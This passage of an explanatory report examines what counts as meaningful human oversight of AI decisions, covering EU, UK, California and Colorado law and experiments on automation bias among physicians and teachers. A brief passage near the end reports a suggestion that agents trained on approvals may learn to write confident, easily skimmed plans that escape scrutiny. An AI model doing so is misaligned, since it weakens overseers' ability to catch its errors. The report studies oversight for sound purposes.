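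Banks expects AI systems to weaken these relationships. A risk score that looks precise can make asking a colleague seem unnecessary, and people who get used to a chatbot that agrees with them may become less willing to hear criticism. These are predictions, and Banks supports the second mainly with research on chatbot users in general, not on professionals at work.

The broader point holds in the benefits office even if the predictions turn out to be wrong. No decoder could get information from the caseworker's brain that the caseworker hasn't yet learned from other people. A colleague may know that a certain employer always pays a month late. The vendor's engineers may know that the system reads only the first page of a document. The claimant may be able to explain the odd payslip in a two-minute phone call.

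Langer and colleagues likewise say that oversight can be spread across a team and several layers of an organisation. Their report includes a talk by the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami, who has studied how ordinary users find and document harms that formal audits miss. Claimants could do the same by comparing their refusal letters.

Spreading oversight over many people risks leaving nobody who meets all the conditions for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate what it can do. Each group has only half of what the tracing condition requires. Power and knowledge can also be split between people. If only the vendor's engineer knows that the system misreads payslips, and only the office manager can suspend it, the wrong refusals will continue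 until the engineer tells the manager.

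## What do laws and regulators count as human involvement?

Lawmakers have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and they have done so for different purposes. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California gives people extra rights when a machine makes an important decision about them without real human involvement, so organisations have a reason to claim that their staff were involved. Colorado's new rules start from the AI system's effect on the person making the decision, and presume that a score influenced anyone who saw it while deciding.

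### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes judging who is eligible for public benefits, so an EU version of the benefits office would normally be the deployer of a high-risk system.

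The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
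- intervene in the system or stop it, through a stop button "or a similar procedure"

This list overlaps with the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The ability to override and stop the system gives an overseer causal power, and the ability to understand it and interpret its output gives them epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias might help with self-control, but the list doesn't include the fourth condition, which concerns the overseer's intentions.

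All five items are abilities, which an overseer can have without using. If the caseworker could have opened the payslips, understood them and rejected the recommendation, the software may satisfy Article 14 even though the caseworker approved the refusal after four seconds. That makes sense for a rule about product design, since a vendor can't force anyone to read. But a claimant could argue that the software doesn't allow people to oversee it "effectively" if it hides the payslips behind three menus.

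Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An office that expects a decision every four seconds is arguably failing to provide that support, although the Act sets no minimum time per decision.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), a deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to check every case, rather than just be able to. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are among the uses where a false match can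 do the most harm.

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028. Vendors who sell click logs as proof of compliance with Article 14 are therefore doing so before the duty applies. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, which may limit the sensors an employer can use on overseers, took effect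 in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

### Symbolic review under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises, and explicit consent.

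An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person to the process and changing nothing else. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this problem in April 2023, in a case that several drivers brought against Uber. The company had deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud, and argued that staff on its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted that argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

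SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. In December 2023, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A claimant whose caseworker follows nearly all of an AI system's recommendations could similarly try to argue that the system's recommendation was the real decision.

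### The UK's test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

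A decision can be legal without meaningful human involvement. If it is significant, such as a refusal of benefits, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive information such as health records. An office that decides disability claims relies on such records, so it has more to gain than most from saying that its caseworkers were meaningfully involved.

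The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to tighten or loosen the test.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a fuller account in draft guidance that it updated on 31 March 2026 and put out for consultation. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

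- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO says people should apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a second caseworker decides a random 50 of every 1,000 claims from the payslips alone, the office learns a lot about how often the AI system is wrong, but the other 950 claimants haven't had a human decision.

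A human must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This counts as meaningful involvement even though a machine collected all the evidence. In another, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay rate for each shift. This doesn't count as meaningful involvement because nobody reviews the result.

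People who design or build a system don't count as involved in its decisions, because their work comes long before any decision about a particular person. Someone who "only inputs the data" before the system makes the decision doesn't count either. The ICO probably had in mind a clerk who types in an application form, but a caseworker whose gaze and brain signals feed into a model plays a similar role without knowing it.

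Another example in the draft is closer to implicit signals. A video service recommends programmes based on what a customer has watched. The ICO says this recommendation "has no meaningful human involvement", though its effect on the customer is usually too small for the extra rights to apply. The customer's behaviour shaped the recommendation, perhaps alone, but the ICO doesn't count that as human involvement. The example is a limited precedent, because the customer is the person the decision is about and nobody asked them to supervise anything. An office that wanted to count its caseworkers' reactions as involvement would still have to explain how they differ from the customer's viewing.

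UK law has a much looser test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The caseworker's four-second click would easily count as human involvement under this test, because the caseworker could have rejected the recommendation. It would probably fail the ICO's test, because the caseworker didn't take the payslips into account.

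### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO has compared what employers believe about human involvement with what their staff do. It questioned employers that use automated recruitment tools, which typically score how well each applicant fits the job. Most of these employers thought the tools only supported people's decisions. They said hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand.

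The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary. Managers facing large numbers of applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO concluded that employers were, in practice, using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

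In an ICO case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and takes only "a glance" at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions.

The manager in this example had access to the evidence, some training and the power to decide differently. The manager also looked briefly at the red candidates and rejected them personally. An eye tracker would have recorded the glance and the recruitment software would have recorded the rejection, but neither record would have changed the ICO's conclusion.

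Human involvement can therefore differ between two people who apply for the same job on the same day. A manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. The candidates who most need someone to notice a mistake are the least likely to get a proper review. The same could happen at the benefits office if caseworkers read complicated claims carefully but approve routine-looking refusals with little checking.

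The ICO lets employers either involve people meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. This seems sensible, because a candidate who is told that their rejection was automated and has a right to challenge it may be better off than one whose rejection a manager has rubber-stamped.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, wants more protection. It published a report on AI on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped in advance by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal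 capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to disagree.

This kind of independence would be hard to achieve at the benefits office, where the caseworker sees the recommendation before anything else. Showing the caseworker the payslips first would help. But the committee can only make recommendations, and the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

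### California asks whether anyone analysed the output

California's rules on automated decision-making take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when larger businesses, or businesses that handle or trade in a lot of personal data, make significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They don't cover public benefits, so a bank deciding on a loan is a better example here than the benefits office.

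The rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means the business uses the technology's output to make the decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three-part test for involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently based on that analysis.

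The second part is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, because being able to analyse the output isn't enough. While the rules were in draft, some businesses asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to count a reviewer who was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without requiring a review of each result. The agency refused in its *FSOR Appendix B*, though it said reviewers don't have to go through "all" the information.

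Other commenters thought the rules were too weak. An earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included many systems that only advise. These commenters argued that the narrower wording would let a company escape the rules by adding a token reviewer, and that people tend to rely too much on automated systems even when they are supposed to check them. Some said that businesses had already used this strategy to avoid a New York City law on hiring algorithms. They wanted the rules to require enough time and resources for the review.

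The agency replied that a business can't "self-certify" that it falls outside the rules, and that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. If a court accepts this reading, a loan officer who approves a rejection after four seconds doesn't count as involved, unless the case was trivial. But the agency declined to mention time in the definition, so a business could still dispute how much time is necessary. The narrower wording also means that a bank whose staff do a real but poor review doesn't owe the applicant any of the extra rights, however strongly the score influenced them.

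### Colorado presumes that a score has influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers some of those cases. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law covers hiring, lending, housing and public benefits, among other areas.

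The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden of proving what influenced a decision on the organisation using the tool. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The rules presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if someone at the organisation reviewed that output before or during the decision.

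The organisation can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. It can show that they:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject

The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager had simply hired the top name on the list, the employer would have no review to cite.

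Under these rules, looking at an AI output counts first as a sign that the output influenced the person. If an employer's eye-tracking records proved that the manager had studied the score for ten seconds, they would help the attorney general establish the presumption. To rebut it, the employer would need evidence of what else the manager considered.

Businesses object to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the attorney general to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The objection has some merit, since the legislature required an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score and ignore it. But only the employer knows how its managers work, and a rejected applicant would have almost no way of proving that a manager used the score.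 The presumption also determines only whether the law applies to the tool. An employer that fails to rebut it has to give notices and offer reviews, but that failure isn't a finding of discrimination.

Colorado separately defines the "meaningful human review" that people can request after an adverse outcome. The organisation must provide it as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

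This definition fits the caseworker's situation better than the others do. The payslips are primary evidence, so a reviewer who reads only the AI system's summary hasn't done the review. The ban on defaulting to the output goes further than the EU's requirement that systems enable people to remain aware of automation bias, because a person can be aware of the bias and still click "approve". But Colorado guarantees this kind of review only to people who ask for it after the decision, and many won't ask.

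Organisations must tell people what role an AI system played in an adverse outcome. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require them to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, a landlord uses software to score applicants and set their security deposits. The landlord would have to tell an applicant facing a higher deposit that an employee reviewed the score and the information behind it. Because this notice would be in writing, a company that exaggerated its employee's role would be giving a record of that claim to the person with the most reason to dispute it.

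The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general can't enforce it yet. Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it decides a challenge by the AI company xAI, and describes the rules as adopted but not yet final. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reports the suspension and says xAI sued in April 2026 over the law's predecessor.

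### Applying the tests to implicit signals

None of these tests mentions eye tracking, hesitation or brain signals as a form of human involvement, so the table below is an inference from what they require of a person. As before, the benefits office records the caseworker's gaze and hesitations for training, and freezes a case when the decoder detects an ErrP.

| Requirement | Gaze | Pause | ErrP | Click |
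|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the output and the system's limits (EU, UK, California, Colorado) | No: people can look without understanding | No: confusion also causes pauses | No: surprise is enough to cause one | Not by itself: depends on training and information |
| Considering relevant evidence (UK, California, Colorado) | Not by itself: reading requires looking, but also thought | No: the caseworker may be thinking of something else | No: it shows at most that they noticed something | Not by itself: they can click without opening the payslips |
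| Authority to change the outcome (EU, UK, California, Colorado) | No | No | No: it can only delay the case | Yes, if they are free to reject |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect (UK) | No: it affects only later versions | No: it affects only later versions | Only if a person then reviews the frozen case | Yes, if it follows a real review |
| Ability to override or stop the system (EU) | Only as a deliberate command | No | No: the caseworker doesn't choose to stop the case | Yes, if the software offers the option |

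Of the three signals, a click is again the best evidence of human involvement, but whether it counts still depends on things the software doesn't record when someone clicks, such as whether the caseworker understood the recommendation and had time to check it. The ICO's recruitment findings show that regulators will examine what happened before the click.

Implicit signals could still support a process that meets the tests. Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and an alarm that responds to ErrPs might be one, if it prompted the caseworker to open the payslips and think again. The human involvement would then be the caseworker's second look, not the ErrP that prompted it.

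Under the ICO's draft, at least, an office couldn't use such alarms to decide which claims get any human review. In the earlier example, the decoder flagged 206 of 1,000 cases. If the caseworker properly examined only those, the other 794 claimants would have had no meaningful human involvement in their cases, and 10 of them would have received a bad decision.

The tests can also cover people who use gaze or brain signals deliberately, because none of them requires people to use their hands. An engineer who stops a robot arm by looking at a red square is using what Article 14 calls "a similar procedure" to a stop button. If the engineer is competent, trained and authorised, there seems to be no legal reason to treat the look differently from pressing a button, although no court has yet considered such a case.

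### Feedback used in training

Most of the experiments described earlier fall outside these rules, because the people in them were helping to train a system and nobody was making a decision about anyone. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight while a system is in use, and the Act largely excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. California's rules apply when a business uses the technology to make a significant decision. In Colorado, a company that builds a system solely for research doesn't count as a developer unless the research uses the system to make important decisions about people.

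Many of the products that learn most from implicit signals are also outside the rules once they are running. Colorado excludes advertising, search, content moderation and product recommendations from the decisions it regulates. The ICO thinks that recommending a video usually affects the viewer too little for the rules to apply, with exceptions such as a game that profiles children to keep them playing. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart emojis, these rules wouldn't have required a person to review each reply. Even if the rules had required review, users' hearts wouldn't have counted as one.

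This is mostly reasonable, because requiring someone to consider the evidence behind every mouse movement in a training set would make the method impossible and wouldn't obviously protect anybody. But the standards above apply to something else, so a developer can describe its training as having a human in the loop without meeting any of them, and people who hear the phrase may not realise this.

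Other duties do apply to training data. Data protection law generally covers recordings of an identifiable person's gaze or brain activity, whatever the developer's purpose. From January, Colorado will require developers to tell deployers, as far as they know, what categories of data they used for training. Under the August draft, the description would have to be detailed enough to show whether the training data included biometric data. A benefits office might learn from such a description that its vendor had trained the software on caseworkers' eye movements.

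The rules on human involvement matter again when the retrained system recommends refusing someone's claim. Like the work of the engineers who built the system, the caseworkers' earlier reactions may have made the recommendation better or worse. But both came before this claimant applied, so someone still has to read the claimant's payslips.

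## How often do people catch the errors of the AI systems they review?

Reading the payslips helps a claimant only if the caseworker notices the mistake. In recent experiments, people rejected or corrected between about 20% and 75% of wrong AI outputs, depending on their experience and how the AI system presented its answer. Most of these experiments were in medicine, where researchers can check each decision against a known diagnosis.

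### Why people accept wrong outputs

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to.

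A caseworker makes a commission error by approving the software's wrong refusal even though an attached payslip contradicts it. If the software is meant to highlight missing documents but overlooks one, a caseworker who relies on the highlighting and never looks for the document makes an omission error.

People rely too much on automation particularly when they are busy or short of time, according to a brief from AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research. Organisations often buy AI tools to save time, and careful checking uses up that time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

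Checking is less rewarding when an AI system is usually right. Suppose a caseworker takes three minutes to check each recommendation and catches every bad one. They will find one every 15 minutes on average if 200 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, but only one every two and a half hours if 20 are. A caseworker who has found nothing all morning may well start to skim, although each remaining error does the claimant as much harm as before.

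### A failing AI system and 48 physicians

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. They recruited 48 people, 18 of them final-year medical students, and told them the system had been 96% accurate in testing. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.

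The researchers had edited the system's recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further hint that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. There were two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of those wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% they would have rejected by guessing at random.

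In the first block, the reviewers also scored lower than the AI system would have alone, at 81% against 90%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

At first, the physicians could reasonably defer to the system, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the system really is 96% accurate, and the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the system is right 86% of the time. If its accuracy drops to 50%, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and the physician should stop deferring. The main clue to the drop is that disagreements rise from about 22% of cases to 50%, but a physician could also take this as a sign that their own judgment is failing.

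Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned themselves instead of the AI.

Because the first answers stayed steady, tiredness is also unlikely to explain the drop in final accuracy, at least in that half of the group. However, a laboratory test with headphones and no patient is very different from work in a clinic, and a real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to zero in 40 cases.

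### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Radiologists have taken part in several similar experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

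| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. False alarms had no effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans, but there were only three of them. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

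The mammogram figures probably overstate the problem in real clinics, where AI suggestions are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The experiment also had no readings without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

Omission errors may be worse. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases again with a commercial AI tool.

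In 14 mammography cases, an AI tool missed the cancer. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases slightly less when they used the AI.

The same readers did better on the AI's false alarms when they used the tool. In another 14 cases, it marked something suspicious in a healthy breast. Readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had filled the test with cases that the AI got wrong, so the figures don't describe ordinary screening. Still, they suggest that readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but may not search as carefully where there is no mark. Similarly, the caseworker at the benefits office could be least likely to open a payslip that the AI's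 summary leaves out.

The way an AI system presents its answer matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

Radiologists adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 25–31% of the time when it stated them plainly, 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and 63–80% when it put them first in a ranked list of five. A list may make the top answer look as though someone has already considered the alternatives.

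The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats. Its first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, but only four with the reasoning. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may also replace it with another wrong one. Still, with the plain format, radiologists rejected roughly 70–75% of the wrong diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* gives a similar figure for a study in Milan, in which readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

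### Do people defer more to machines than to colleagues?

People also follow bad advice from other people, so a fair test has to change only the stated source of the advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran such a test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own mark.

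The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The rest saw a student who had one answer right and deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct.

| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
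| Harsh mark (5, should be 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient mark (5, should be 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI system had given them. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' age, education and region, while the averages in the table differ by 14%. The difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance.

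In *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's summary of the research, Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI system "as competence". The evidence for this is weaker. The teachers answered questions about the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and the paper reports that they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient.

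The mark itself mattered more than who teachers thought had given it. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair mark, and even those who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points away on average. The teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers, so the difficulty of checking can't fully explain their deference.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

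Automation bias therefore seems to be partly an ordinary tendency to follow advice, which AI makes stronger in some situations. If benefits caseworkers behave as the teachers did, a wrong refusal is one of those situations, because it is a harsh error labelled as coming from AI. Nobody appears to have tested this with caseworkers.

### Where people do better

Some overseers do catch errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who worked with the model AMIE reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers say that the cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations and that working with the model led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed. Some of the reported hallucinations were easy to check, such as a feature of a heart scan that the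 scan report never mentioned.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that found no sign that physicians simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. But the result would be the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

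The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Such results are possible even if readers miss many of the AI's mistakes, as long as the AI makes few of them and finds cancers that people would have overlooked.

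People can also fail by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, and some may have asked it poor questions. But the result shows why an office shouldn't treat a high rate of overrides as proof of good oversight.

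Ability also varies between people. David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgments with those of six facial-recognition systems. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that scores varied widely and that the systems agreed most with the highest scorers. Dobolyi says an average person "may not be better than a specific model".

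The research measured agreement about faces and didn't ask anyone to review an AI's match, but it suggests that an organisation should test people's ability at the task before making them overseers. If the police ask a poor face-matcher to confirm an AI's match, the confirmation is worth little even if that person is alert and conscientious.

### Remedies

One popular remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because people who see the answer first tend to anchor on it. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first, and participants who did so often gave up their own view after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the last block, they got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance.

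Evidence that explanations help people catch AI errors is mixed. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the gain may have come mainly from accepting more of the correct ones.

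*From model failure to system harm* cites an experiment with 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI didn't significantly reduce that loss.

Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done worse without the course.

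Other remedies change the overseer's job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, grouping related actions for review, and removing targets that reward high output. They also suggest that people who benefit from an approval shouldn't be the ones to give it. These proposals address the causes of poor review more directly than telling people to be careful, but Mitchell and colleagues list them as options and didn't test them together.

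Some failures are invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor can correctly dismiss a false alert but can't calculate the model's error rate from a few patients. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers monitor systems across many patients, with doctors contributing what they see.

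### Does reviewing AI erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

AI agents repeatedly ask for permission, and people gradually stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which people would scrutinize even less.

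The best direct evidence for loss of skill comes from Poland, where four medical centres introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

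That drop is worrying, but the comparison had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. The drop also has to be weighed against the AI's benefits. In a separate randomised trial, the AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

The evidence about AI agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on software developers' accounts of losing concentration while supervising coding agents. They also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. But writing an essay with a chatbot is a different task from reviewing an agent's actions, and lower connectivity doesn't show that anyone became worse at reviewing.

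The loop between tired approvals and training is plausible because Wen and colleagues found that their judges made more mistakes after a model had learned from human approval. But that experiment didn't involve fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop only as a possibility.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose.

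The evidence that people often review AI badly is much stronger than the evidence that reviewing makes them worse at it. People can review badly without losing any skill. In the heart-sound experiment, participants accepted the AI's wrong answers even though they could still classify the sounds by themselves. Practising without AI still seems a sensible precaution. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may help preserve skills, though it didn't improve final decisions in their experiment.

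### How implicit signals compare

These failures affect implicit signals too, since sensors can't record a reaction to an error that nobody noticed. Someone who trusts the system may also look as calm as someone who has checked its answer. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations. A vendor that counted acceptance as positive feedback would have labelled those recommendations as good.

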